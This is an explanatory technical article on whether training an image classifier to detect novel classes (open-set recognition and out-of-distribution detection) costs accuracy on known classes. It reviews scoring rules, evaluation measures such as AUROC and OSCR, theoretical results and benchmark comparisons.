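# Classifying known classes and detecting novel ones with one neural network: the trade-off and whether it can be avoided

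## What are the two tasks, and how is success at each measured?

Image classification means assigning a picture to one class from a fixed list. Engineers train a neural network on labelled examples of every class on the list, then test it on new pictures of the same classes. Once in use, the network will also receive pictures of classes that aren't on the list. For example, a network for naming birds will eventually receive a photograph of a species missing from its training set, and it should then answer that the bird is none of the species it knows. Researchers in two fields, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, look for ways to make a network recognize such cases while still naming the known classes correctly. Researchers disagree about how much these two aims conflict.

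In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) turned the bird case into an experiment, using a standard photo collection, Caltech-UCSD Birds. They trained a network on 100 species (the known classes, meaning those with labelled examples in the training set) and held back another 100 (the novel classes, which appear only once the network is in use). They skipped the usual pre-training on ImageNet, a large general photo collection, because some of its classes overlap with the birds. The network's closed-set accuracy, the share of known-class test pictures that get the right label when nothing may be rejected, was 86.2%. Its score for telling known species from novel ones, on a scale where 50% is guessing, was 88.3% when the novel birds had little in common with the known ones and 79.3% when they shared more traits, such as bill shape or breast colour.

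### From pixels to probabilities

The network's layers turn the pixels of a picture into a list of numbers, the features. For each known class, the last layer then takes a weighted sum of those features. The result is the class's logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. With K known classes there are K logits, z_1 to z_K, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

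p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

Because of the division, the K probabilities always add up to 100%, whatever the picture shows. With 100 species on the list, the top species gets at least 1%, and no probability is left for "none of these". Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, point out that this results from how the classifier is built, not from poor training. Even when the picture is strange, the probabilities are often far from equal, because exponentials turn small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top digit got an average probability of 91%.

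Softmax also discards information about the size of the logits. It depends only on the differences between them, so the logits (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) both give the top class 79%, although the second set is much larger. The lost information can matter for detecting novel classes. In a small digit network, Dhamija and colleagues found that the feature vector had an average length of 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for images of other things.

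### Two fields, largely one problem

Open-set recognition is the task of classifying known classes and rejecting novel ones. Its formal statement comes from Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They start from a single class of interest and a function f, with f(x) = 1 if the system recognises input x as that class and f(x) = 0 if it does not. "Open space", O, is the region far from all the training data. Let S be a large ball that holds both O and the training examples of the class. The open space risk is then

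R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

or, in words, the fraction of everything the system accepts that lies far from anything it has seen. Open-set recognition means finding the f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ · R_E(f)

where R_E is the error on the training data and the constant λ sets how much that error weighs. A system that accepts only a tight region around its examples keeps R_O small but may turn away good members of the class, and a generous system runs the opposite risk. So the definition has a balance built into it. It doesn't follow that every gain on one side must be a loss on the other.

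Scheirer and colleagues offer their ratio as only one possible way to express the risk, and it is hard to compute for real images. Most deep-learning work uses a simpler set-up, described in Vaze and colleagues. The test images come from a mix of known and novel classes, and for each image the system returns probabilities over the known classes and a single number for whether the image belongs to any of them. By contrast, the older classifier with a reject option refuses doubtful cases but still assumes that every input belongs to some known class, as Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) explain in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*.

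Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a problem is. In the form that Geng and colleagues corrected, it reads

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (training classes + test classes))

For the birds, with 100 species in training and 200 in testing, this gives about 18%. The measure depends only on the number of classes, not on what they look like, which is a serious weakness. On ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues found that going from 1,000 novel classes to 10,000 lowered the detection score by only about 0.6 points, while choosing novel classes closer in meaning to the known ones lowered it by 5 to 6.

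OOD detection means flagging inputs from a distribution other than the training one. In principle this is broader than open-set recognition, but *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that most of the work concerns new classes. Its definition adds that detection should not harm classification of the known ones. The visible differences between the two fields are in how researchers set up experiments. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset, for example training on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles) and testing with the other four as novel. They also tend to avoid extra training data. OOD researchers train on all of CIFAR-10 and use other datasets as the unknown, and many of them allow extra training data. Those other datasets can contain known classes. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues,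 2022), a shared test suite for such methods, removed 1,207 pictures from one supposedly novel dataset because they showed CIFAR-10 classes. Since the two fields study nearly the same problem, "novelty detection" below refers to both and means deciding whether an input belongs to any known class.

### A new class or an odd picture?

A pencil sketch of a cardinal looks very different from the photographs in the training set, but it still belongs to a known class. Researchers call this kind of change covariate shift, and they call the arrival of new classes semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, so an image can differ greatly from the training data on one and only slightly on the other.

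Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a system should accept the sketch and name the bird, since coping with new appearances is much of the point of machine learning. In some settings, such as medical imaging, one may prefer a system that refuses anything unlike its training pictures. For novelty detection in the sense used here, though, the sketch counts as known.

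In the experiments of *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), most detectors improved greatly as the novel classes grew more distant in meaning, but changes in appearance also disturbed them. A method that separates animal photographs from handwritten digits may therefore be detecting little more than image style, which is a reason to be wary of such easy tests. The bird test is stricter because all its images are photographs of birds.

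### Scores and thresholds

Novelty detection needs a number to compare with a threshold, the novelty score. Three common ones come straight from the logits of a finished classifier. In the form given here, a higher value means a more familiar input (despite the name):

- Maximum softmax probability: MSP(x) = max p_k
- Maximum logit score: MLS(x) = max z_k
- Negative energy: −E(x) = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

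MSP is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit, and Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed energy (their version has an extra temperature setting, here equal to 1). Whichever score s one picks, the rule is the same:

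accept x and give its top label if s(x) > τ; reject x if s(x) ≤ τ

Engineers can set the threshold τ using known pictures alone, for instance so that 95% of them pass.

Take the two sets of logits from before, (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10). MSP is 0.79 for both. MLS gives 2 and 12, and negative energy gives 2.24 and 12.24. The three scores are related by a simple identity:

log MSP = MLS − (−E)

Both terms on the right tend to be larger for known inputs, so subtracting them cancels part of the signal a detector needs. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 picture with a photograph of a house number. Their top probabilities are 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11.

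MSP can also fail when two known species look alike. If a photograph clearly shows one of two nearly identical sparrows, the two species split the probability, MSP drops to about 50%, and the system may reject a familiar bird. The maximum logit can stay high in this case. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the two scores performed within 0.14 points of each other on CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes. On Places365, which has 365 scene types, using the maximum logit instead of MSP raised average detection from 76.0% to 85.8%.

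### Counting successes

Those percentages are values of AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a random known input scores as more familiar than a random novel one, with ties counting as half. Six invented pictures are enough to calculate it by hand.

| Picture | Class | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | known | 9 | right |
| B | known | 7 | wrong |
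| C | known | 4 | right |
| D | novel | 6 | none is right |
| E | novel | 3 | none is right |
| F | novel | 2 | none is right |

Three known pictures (A, B and C) and three novel ones (D, E and F) make nine pairs. A and B each score higher than all three novel pictures, while C scores higher than E and F but lower than D. The known picture scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 88.9%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that any strictly increasing rescaling leaves it unchanged.

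FPR95 uses one threshold instead of all of them. It is the share of novel inputs that pass when τ is set so that 95% of known inputs pass, so lower is better. With only three known pictures, all three have to pass, so τ is just below 4. D also passes, and FPR95 is 33%. The same change can look much larger on one measure than on the other. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on a CIFAR-10 classifier, average FPR95 fell from 51.0% to 33.0%, while AUROC rose from 90.9% to 91.9%.

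Neither measure looks at the labels. Picture B has the wrong species name and still contributes three wins to AUROC, and the result would be the same if A and C had wrong names too. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) criticises AUROC on this ground and recommends the open-set classification rate, or OSCR, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced. OSCR is a curve that plots two quantities against each other as τ moves:

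CCR(τ) = share of known inputs with the right label and a score above τ

FPR(τ) = share of novel inputs with a score above τ

When τ is below every score, CCR (the correct classification rate) equals closed-set accuracy, here two out of three, and the network accepts every novel picture. At τ = 3.5, CCR is still two thirds and FPR falls to one third. At τ = 6.5, the network accepts no novel pictures, but CCR falls to one third because the network also rejects C.

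Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. This area is the share of pairs of one known and one novel picture in which the known picture has the right label and also outscores the novel one. In the example it is five ninths, or 56%. The area therefore cannot exceed closed-set accuracy or AUROC. For the bird network it was 79.8% with the easier novel species and 73.1% with the harder ones. *GHOST* (2025), which uses OSCR as its main measure, warns against relying on the area because it combines all thresholds, while a system in use runs at only one.

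### Two costs and three designs

Picture C shows one way novelty detection can lose correct answers. The network had the right species, but a strict threshold withheld it. We call this the threshold effect. It doesn't change the classifier, and lowering τ restores the answer but also accepts some novel birds. Not every rejection of a known picture is an example of this effect. Rejecting B doesn't lower CCR, because the network had given it the wrong label.

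Training a network to detect novel classes can also lower its accuracy, separately from the effect of the threshold. Suppose engineers retrain the network to lower the scores of pictures like D. All its weights may shift, and it might then give picture A the wrong species name, which no threshold setting can fix. To measure this drop, engineers can compare closed-set accuracy with and without the detection training, rejecting nothing in either case. The drop is negative if the extra training improves the classifier. On an OSCR plot, the drop from training is the gap between the two networks' curves at the end where every input passes, and the drop from the threshold is the fall along a single network's curve as τ rises. A finding that detection training left accuracy intact applies only to the drop from training. It doesn't show how many correct answers a threshold will reject, and a threshold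 that passes 95% of known inputs rejects one in twenty of them by design.

Which of these losses can occur depends on how the system is built. The simplest design is a plain classifier with a post-hoc detector, which computes a score such as MLS from the finished network without changing its weights. This design therefore loses no classification accuracy to training for detection. Detection can improve only through a better score or a better classifier, and Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tend to detect novel classes better.

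A shared network trains one set of features for both tasks. The training often includes auxiliary outliers, which are pictures from outside the known classes that stand in for novel ones. In outlier exposure, the classifier learns to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it receives an outlier. Another version adds a background class, an extra output that means "none of the known classes". Bitterwolf and colleagues also tried a network whose extra output is a yes-or-no detector with its own loss, so that the two tasks affect each other only through the weights they share. In a shared network, training for one task can worsen performance on the other, but it might also improve it.

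The remaining design pairs an ordinary classifier with a separate binary detector, a second network trained only to tell known inputs from others. The classifier keeps its weights, so here too, training for detection doesn't reduce its classification accuracy. As in the other two designs, though, the detection threshold still causes some known inputs to be rejected. This design also requires training and running a second network, and the detector has to learn what known birds have in common without the species labels or the features that the classifier learned from them.

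## Must learning one task harm the other in principle?

In principle, a network can learn to detect novel classes without losing accuracy on known ones, even though it uses the same weights for both tasks. If accuracy had to fall even for an ideal network, with unlimited training data and the ability to represent any function, the conflict would lie in the tasks themselves. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what such a network would learn under several common training methods, and none of them requires accuracy to fall.

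### What an ideal network learns

Their analysis uses two quantities. One is p(i|x), the probability that an input x comes from the known classes (i stands for "in-distribution"). The other is p(y|x,i), the probability of class y given that x does come from a known class. If p(x|i) and p(x|o) describe how often x turns up among known inputs and among auxiliary outliers, and p(i) and p(o) are the shares of the two groups in training, then

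p(i|x) = 1 / (1 + r), where r = [p(o)·p(x|o)] / [p(i)·p(x|i)]

So p(i|x) depends on which outliers the engineers chose.

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. If the right answer at input x is k with probability t_k, and the network outputs q_k, the average loss is −(t_1 log q_1 + t_2 log q_2 + …), which is smallest when every q_k equals t_k. An ordinary classifier trains only on known classes, so its ideal output is p(k|x,i). To find the ideal output of a network that also trains on outliers, we only have to work out the new t_k.

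With a background class, the network should ideally output the true probability of each class, which is p(i|x)·p(k|x,i) for known class k and 1 − p(i|x) for background.

Outlier exposure has no extra output. When x is an outlier, the target is 1/K for each of the K known classes. Averaging over the two cases gives

q_k = p(i|x)·p(k|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x))/K

This is a blend of the ordinary classifier's answer and a uniform one.

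Energy training works differently. Liu and colleagues added a penalty to the usual classification loss, which applies when a known input has an energy above a limit m_in or an outlier has an energy below a higher limit m_out. Since softmax ignores a constant added to every logit and energy does not, an ideal network can satisfy the two parts of the loss independently. Its class probabilities are those of an ordinary classifier, p(k|x,i), and its energy is

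E(x) = p(i|x)·m_in + (1 − p(i|x))·m_out

The more likely the input is to be known, the lower the energy.

From these solutions Bitterwolf and colleagues read off three novelty scores:

- s1 = p(i|x). This is one minus the background output, and negative energy ranks inputs in the same order.
- s2 = p(i|x) · max p(k|x,i). This is the highest known-class output of a network with a background class.
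- s3 = p(i|x) · (max p(k|x,i) − 1/K) + 1/K. This is the top probability after outlier exposure.

In every case, the known classes keep the same order of probability. A background class multiplies all their probabilities by the same positive number, outlier exposure does that and then adds the same constant to each, and energy training leaves them unchanged. The most probable known class therefore stays the same, so closed-set accuracy need not fall.

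### Four species and one doubtful photograph

The probabilities themselves can change a lot. Suppose a network knows four bird species and, for one photograph, p(y|x,i) = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The ideal outputs depend on how likely the bird is to belong to a known species.

| Output | 60% chance of a known species | 55% chance of a known species |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, top species | 0.52 | 0.4975 |
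| Outlier exposure, each other species | 0.16 | 0.1675 |
| Background class, top species | 0.42 | 0.385 |
| Background class, each other species | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Background class, rejection | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Outlier exposure has lowered the network's confidence in the top species from 0.7 to about 0.5, but that species still leads by a wide margin. With a background class, a system that picks its largest output names the bird at 60% and rejects it at 55%, although the ranking of the four species is the same in both columns.

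If all errors are equally bad, rejection is the better choice here, even though the bird is more likely known than not. The 55% probability that it is known is split among four species, so naming the top one would be right 38.5% of the time, while rejecting would be right 45% of the time. When the photograph does show the top species, the system rejects an image it would otherwise have classified correctly. This is the threshold effect from the previous section. Engineers could recover the correct answer, for instance, by accepting whenever s1 is above 0.5 and then choosing the most likely of the four species.

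### The scores are not interchangeable

A second photograph has a 90% chance of showing a known species, but if it does, the most likely species has a probability of only 0.48. This photograph scores higher than the first on s1 (0.90 against 0.60) and slightly higher on s2 (0.432 against 0.42). It scores lower on s3 (0.457 against 0.52) because s3 gives more weight to the classifier's certainty.

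Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a case where this weighting makes outlier exposure fail completely. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin differs by country and the other is the same everywhere, and half of the training photographs show the common side. The outliers are poker chips. An ideal classifier can only give every country a probability of 1/K for the common side, and outlier exposure trains it to do the same for poker chips. So s3 is 1/K for both, and no threshold separates the common side of a coin from a poker chip. Both s1 and s2 separate them easily. Accuracy doesn't suffer, as nobody could name the country from the common side anyway. Detection fails because the same class probabilities have to represent both doubt about which country issued the coin and doubt about whether the object is a coin at all.

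s1 is optimal when the novel inputs met in use resemble the training outliers, but it can be useless when they don't. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a detector to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from random noise. It separated the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%, but its AUROC was 47.3% when the novel inputs were photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes. When the kind of novel input is not known in advance, they recommend s2, which also uses the classifier.

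### The best possible system

So far the argument has concerned particular training methods. One can also ask what the best system would be, however anyone trained it. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, set a cost c_in for rejecting a known input, a cost c_out for accepting a novel one, and a cost of 1 − c_in − c_out for accepting a known input and mislabelling it. They proved that the cheapest policy rejects x when

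(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − max p(k|x,i)) + c_out · p(x|o)/p(x|i) > c_in

and otherwise names the most probable known class. Here p(x|o) describes the novel inputs met in use. The classifier in this policy is the ordinary one. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, reached the same conclusion for a system that must accept some minimum share of known inputs: if an optimal system exists, engineers can replace its classifier with the ideal ordinary classifier and it stays optimal. That is about as clear a "no" as theory can give to the question of whether the two tasks must conflict.

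Perfect classification doesn't prevent detection, but it doesn't guarantee it either, because the rejection rule depends on a ratio that an ordinary classifier doesn't supply. Suppose a picture fits four known species equally well. The classifier gives each of them 25%, whether the chance of a novel species is 1% or 99%, because p(y|x,i) is conditional on the bird belonging to a known species. Narasimhan and colleagues use a case of this kind to prove that MSP can disagree with the optimal rule at every threshold.

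### What known classes alone can teach

The missing ratio has to come from somewhere, and in open-set recognition engineers often train without any outliers. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm can learn both tasks from known-class examples alone. For a system h, let R_in(h) be its average loss on known inputs, counting wrong labels and rejections, and R_out(h) its average loss on novel ones. If a share α of all inputs is novel, the total is

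R_α(h) = (1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h)

The problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, gets as close as we like to the lowest R_α in its family of functions. It must do this for every α and every pair of known and novel distributions under consideration.

Fang and colleagues found a condition that any learnable problem of this kind must meet:

lowest R_α = (1 − α) · lowest R_in + α · lowest R_out

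The right side of the equation allows one function to be best for known inputs and another to be best for novel inputs, while the left side uses a single function for both. The equation therefore comes close to a formal statement that there is no trade-off.

The condition fails when known and novel inputs overlap. Suppose there is one known species, and a fifth of its photographs show only a distant silhouette. A fifth of the photographs of a novel species show the same kind of silhouette. A system can bring R_in to 0 by accepting everything, or R_out to 0 by rejecting everything. But it must either accept the silhouettes or reject them, so with α at one half and a loss of 1 per error, its total can't go below 0.1. More training data can't lower that minimum. Fang and colleagues proved that the condition fails whenever such an overlap exists and the family contains functions that bring R_in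 and R_out, each separately, to zero or arbitrarily close to it. If the distributions are unrestricted, a family is learnable only if all its functions accept exactly the same inputs.

Even without overlap, detection is unlearnable if three conditions hold: for every input, some function in the family rejects it; functions in the family can accept infinitely many inputs; and the family has a finite VC dimension. (The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. For ordinary classification, a finite value normally means that learning is possible.) For fully connected networks, and for detectors that threshold MSP or energy, Fang and colleagues showed that some architecture makes the problem learnable without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This result assumes that confusing two known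 classes is penalized no more than rejecting a known input. Digital pictures are finite in number, but a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows more than 10^7,000 pictures, so the guarantee has little practical value.

Fang and colleagues showed that detection is learnable with a suitable family of functions when novel inputs stay at least some fixed distance from all known ones. The result also requires that the input space is compact (closed and bounded, as pixel values are) and that the known classes are themselves learnable. Photographs and handwritten digits may be far enough apart to meet the distance condition, but images of two similar sparrow species may well overlap. Fang and colleagues leave the theory of such close cases open.

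Later work has added both impossibility results and conditions under which detection can be learned. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so the difficulty doesn't come from having to choose a threshold. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies detection without class labels and shows that it can be unlearnable even when known and novel inputs don't overlap and the family of functions is unrestricted. The paper also considers a weaker standard, which lets the number of examples needed vary between distributions with no common upper limit. Under this standard, detection becomes learnable if there is a fixed gap between known and novel inputs, or if the two don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

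All these theorems limit how well a system can detect novel inputs, but they don't show that learning to detect them makes a network worse at classifying known classes.

### Why real training can still cause a conflict

If the classifier does get worse, the cause must be something that the ideal analysis leaves out. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that real training may approach their ideal solutions extremely slowly. The derivation also chooses the best output for each input separately. No real network can do this, because changing the weights to correct the output for one picture alters the outputs for many others. A network may also be too small to represent all the features that both tasks need.

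With limited data, a network trained with outlier exposure can misclassify known birds even when the ideal ranking is unchanged. In the four-species example, an ordinary classifier puts the top species 0.6 ahead of the others. Outlier exposure cuts this lead to 0.36 when p(i|x) is 0.6, and to 0.06 when p(i|x) is 0.1. The order is still right, but for known birds that look like outliers, a much smaller error in the learned probabilities would be enough to reverse it.

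A conflict can also arise at each step of training. Networks learn by following gradients, the directions in which small changes to the weights alter the loss fastest. *Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer* (2026) gives exact gradients for the simple case where training changes only the last layer. Let h(x) be the features of a known picture, p(x) its class probabilities, and e a list with 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. A small step that raises the energy of an outlier x′ changes the classification loss on x in proportion to

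[(e − p(x)) · p(x′)] × [h(x) · h(x′)]

where each dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive value means that the step makes classification worse.

In the four-species example, where the top species is the right answer, the first bracket is 0.18 if the outlier has the same probabilities, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). It is −0.06 if the outlier looks most like the second species, (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). So when the two pictures have similar features, pushing the outlier away does harm if it resembles the correct species and helps a little if it resembles a wrong one. If the features have nothing in common, the second bracket is zero and the step has no effect. This is consistent with the result for energy training, because an ideal network would lower all of the outlier's logits equally, which is harmless, whereas a gradient step lowers the logit of the most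 likely class most.

*The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) proves that, for detectors based on MSP, training on outliers conflicts with correctly classifying known classes whose appearance has changed. The argument depends on the outliers and the altered images being fairly similar, so that lowering confidence on the outliers also lowers it on the altered images. A network could therefore get worse at classifying a pencil sketch of a cardinal while staying accurate on ordinary photographs, and a standard accuracy test would miss the harm.

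The outliers may also include known classes by mistake. A large collection of web pictures will probably contain some cardinals, and outlier exposure then teaches the network to be unsure about them. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) reports that this contamination harms both training and detection, and that clean collections become harder and more expensive to build as they grow.

Classification can harm detection as well, since a classifier has no reason to learn features that don't help it tell the known classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. Cats are easy to tell from airplanes and trucks without any of the details that distinguish them from dogs, and the features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily. A detector based on distances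 between features reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Li and colleagues also took four networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear detector to their features, using labelled examples of the novel pictures themselves. Even with that advantage, the detector couldn't cleanly separate known from novel pictures in the harder collections. (Losses that squeeze each class into a tight cluster may discard still more.)

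Sometimes the features contain information that would reveal a novel class, but the last layer gives it little weight. When the network computes the logit of one class, it gives small weights to features that matter only for other classes. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps the network separate the known classes but hides signs of novelty. For one ImageNet class, the paper compared 40 known pictures with the novel pictures that the network most confidently assigned to that class. The average logits were close, at 8.96 for the known pictures and 8.14 for the novel ones. A score that also compared the features, both before and after weighting, with their usual values for the class gave 0.65 for the known pictures and 0.37 for the novel ones. This score is post-hoc, so closed-set accuracy stays the same. But if the network never learned the difference between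 a cat and a dog, no post-hoc score can recover it, and the features themselves have to change.

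## Does training a network to reject unknown inputs lower its accuracy?

Training a network to reject unknown inputs usually lowers closed-set accuracy by less than two percentage points, and often raises it. A few experiments have found drops of around four points, but the same methods caused almost no drop with other training data. The previous section explained why an ideal network would lose no accuracy, and real networks often come close to that, at least on ordinary test pictures. The evidence is less reassuring for accuracy on altered pictures of known classes.

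### What changes during training

In outlier exposure, each training step uses a batch of labelled known pictures and a batch of outliers. The loss is

L = average over known pictures of [−log p_y] + λ · average over outliers of [−(log p_1 + … + log p_K)/K]

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, where y is the correct class. The second term is smallest when each of the K known classes has probability 1/K, and λ sets its weight.

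Suppose a network trained to classify four bird species gives an outlier the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The outlier term is 1.82, and its minimum is log 4, or 1.39. Its gradient with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − 1/K. A small gradient descent step therefore lowers the first logit in proportion to 0.45 and raises each of the others in proportion to 0.15, so repeated steps flatten the probabilities.

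Training with a background class gives every outlier that class as its label, so the same cross-entropy loss applies to all images. For an outlier, a gradient step raises the background logit and lowers each known-class logit in proportion to that class's current probability.

Energy fine-tuning usually starts from a finished classifier and trains it a little longer. With E for energy and the two limits m_in and m_out from the previous section, the loss is

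L = average over known pictures of [−log p_y + λ · max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + λ · average over outliers of [max(0, m_out − E(x′))²]

If m_out is −2, an outlier with an energy of −6 adds a penalty of 16 (before weighting by λ), and one with an energy of −1 adds nothing. A gradient step on this penalty lowers all the outlier's logits, whereas outlier exposure raises some and lowers others, so their sum stays about the same.

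ARPL+CS (adversarial reciprocal points learning with confusing samples) makes its own outliers. For each known class, the network learns a "reciprocal point" in feature space that represents everything outside the class, and learns to keep the features of that class far from the point. A second network, the generator, learns to produce confusing samples, which are pictures that resemble the known ones, and the classifier learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it receives them. Training on these samples works much like outlier exposure with artificial outliers.

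### A matched comparison

Bitterwolf and colleagues provide the most useful accuracy figures, having used the same network design and image processing for several methods. They took outliers from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, and shrank them to the size of CIFAR images. The FPR95 columns give averages over several test sets, including house numbers, classrooms and artificial noise. For the background class, the novelty score is the highest known-class probability.

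| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 mean FPR95 | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 95.16% | 53.0% | 77.16% | 67.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 95.06% | 15.2% | 77.19% | 35.0% |
| Background class | 95.21% | 16.5% | 77.61% | 33.3% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 94.13% | 18.6% | 73.47% | 35.9% |

Bitterwolf and colleagues write that every method trained with outliers classified better than the plain network. In their results, however, energy fine-tuning did not, and neither did outlier exposure on CIFAR-10.

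Most of the gaps are too small to show a real difference. The 0.10-point gap between the plain classifier and outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 is 10 of the 10,000 test pictures, and each accuracy in the table appears to come from a single trained network. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained some of the methods five times. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure then averaged 77.13% and the background class 77.30%, with standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.35 points, so most of the background class's apparent lead disappeared. They give no repeated runs for the plain classifier, so nobody can tell from these data whether either method is slightly better or worse than ordinary training.

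Energy fine-tuning lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 3.69 points, or 369 test images, which is many times the variation between runs of the other methods. But the energy network was also trained differently. It was a finished plain classifier that was trained for ten more epochs (passes through the training set) with outliers, while the outlier exposure and background-class networks were trained with outliers for all 100 epochs. The drop may come from the extra loss term or from the way the network was fine-tuned.

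Some evidence supports the second explanation, or at least counts against the idea that energy training always lowers accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested the energy networks published by Liu and colleagues, which used outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of images from the web. Those networks reached 95.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.84% for the corresponding plain classifier, and 75.70% on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.96%.

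Giving outliers more weight in training can improve rejection with little loss of accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues varied this weight, λ, from 0.1 to 2 in outlier exposure on CIFAR-100. Mean FPR95 fell from 52.4% to 33.3%, while accuracy fell from 77.28% to 76.95%, a decline only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs. Accuracy also didn't fall steadily as λ increased, although it should have if learning to reject reduced it.

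All three training methods greatly improved detection on the easy tests but made it worse on the hardest one, which the averages don't show. In the hardest test, CIFAR-100 supplied the known classes and CIFAR-10 the novel ones. The plain classifier accepted 80.6% of the novel pictures as known, compared with 84.6% for outlier exposure, 84.5% for the background-class network and 92.8% for the energy network. Preserving accuracy is therefore not enough to make the training worthwhile.

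### The choice of outliers matters more than the loss

A network can learn features from outliers that also help it classify known classes. With Tiny Images as outliers, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.84% for the plain network to 95.74% with outlier exposure and 95.63% with a background class. These outliers resemble the known pictures in style and subject because CIFAR-10 itself came from Tiny Images, though the researchers excluded a set of CIFAR pictures from them. They also tested nine broad animal classes made from ImageNet, with the remaining ImageNet classes as outliers. Accuracy there rose from 96.34% for the plain network to 97.10% with outlier exposure and 97.50% with a background class.

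Using house numbers as outliers gave no such benefit. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 94.80% with outlier exposure and 94.51% with the background class, both slightly below the plain network's accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues had expected this, since features that help recognize house numbers are hardly useful for recognizing animals and vehicles.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, by Wang, Vaze and Han, reports larger losses in accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs with a ResNet-18. The paper used two sets of outliers: 300,000 random images, and YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million web photographs.

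| Known classes | Plain | Outlier exposure, 300,000 images | Outlier exposure, YFCC-15M | ARPL+CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten of CIFAR-10 | 95.45% | 94.16% | 95.47% | 91.02% |
| Six of CIFAR-10 | 97.13% | 97.80% | 97.52% | 96.96% |
| Four of CIFAR-10, tested against 10 novel classes | 96.60% | 98.30% | 97.76% | 96.77% |
| Four of CIFAR-10, tested against 50 novel classes | 96.80% | 97.92% | 97.29% | 96.69% |
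| Part of TinyImageNet | 83.40% | 83.40% | 87.30% | 86.91% |

In the first row, accuracy falls by 4.43 points with ARPL+CS and by 1.29 points with outlier exposure, which looks like clear evidence of a trade-off. Accuracy also fell with both methods, though by less, on a different network design, DenseNet-121, so the losses aren't specific to one design.

The other rows make a general loss of accuracy seem unlikely. ARPL+CS loses only 0.17 points on six of the same ten classes and gains 3.51 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it reaches 78.86%, against 78.69% for the plain classifier. If the two tasks unavoidably conflicted, the loss would be unlikely to disappear on CIFAR-100, which is harder and has ten times as many classes. The training settings may have suited some datasets better than others, but Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

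Outlier exposure shows a similar pattern. With the 300,000 images, it lowered accuracy by 1.53 points on CIFAR-100 but raised it on all three of the small CIFAR-10 problems. Replacing these images with YFCC-15M eliminated the drop in accuracy on the full CIFAR-10.

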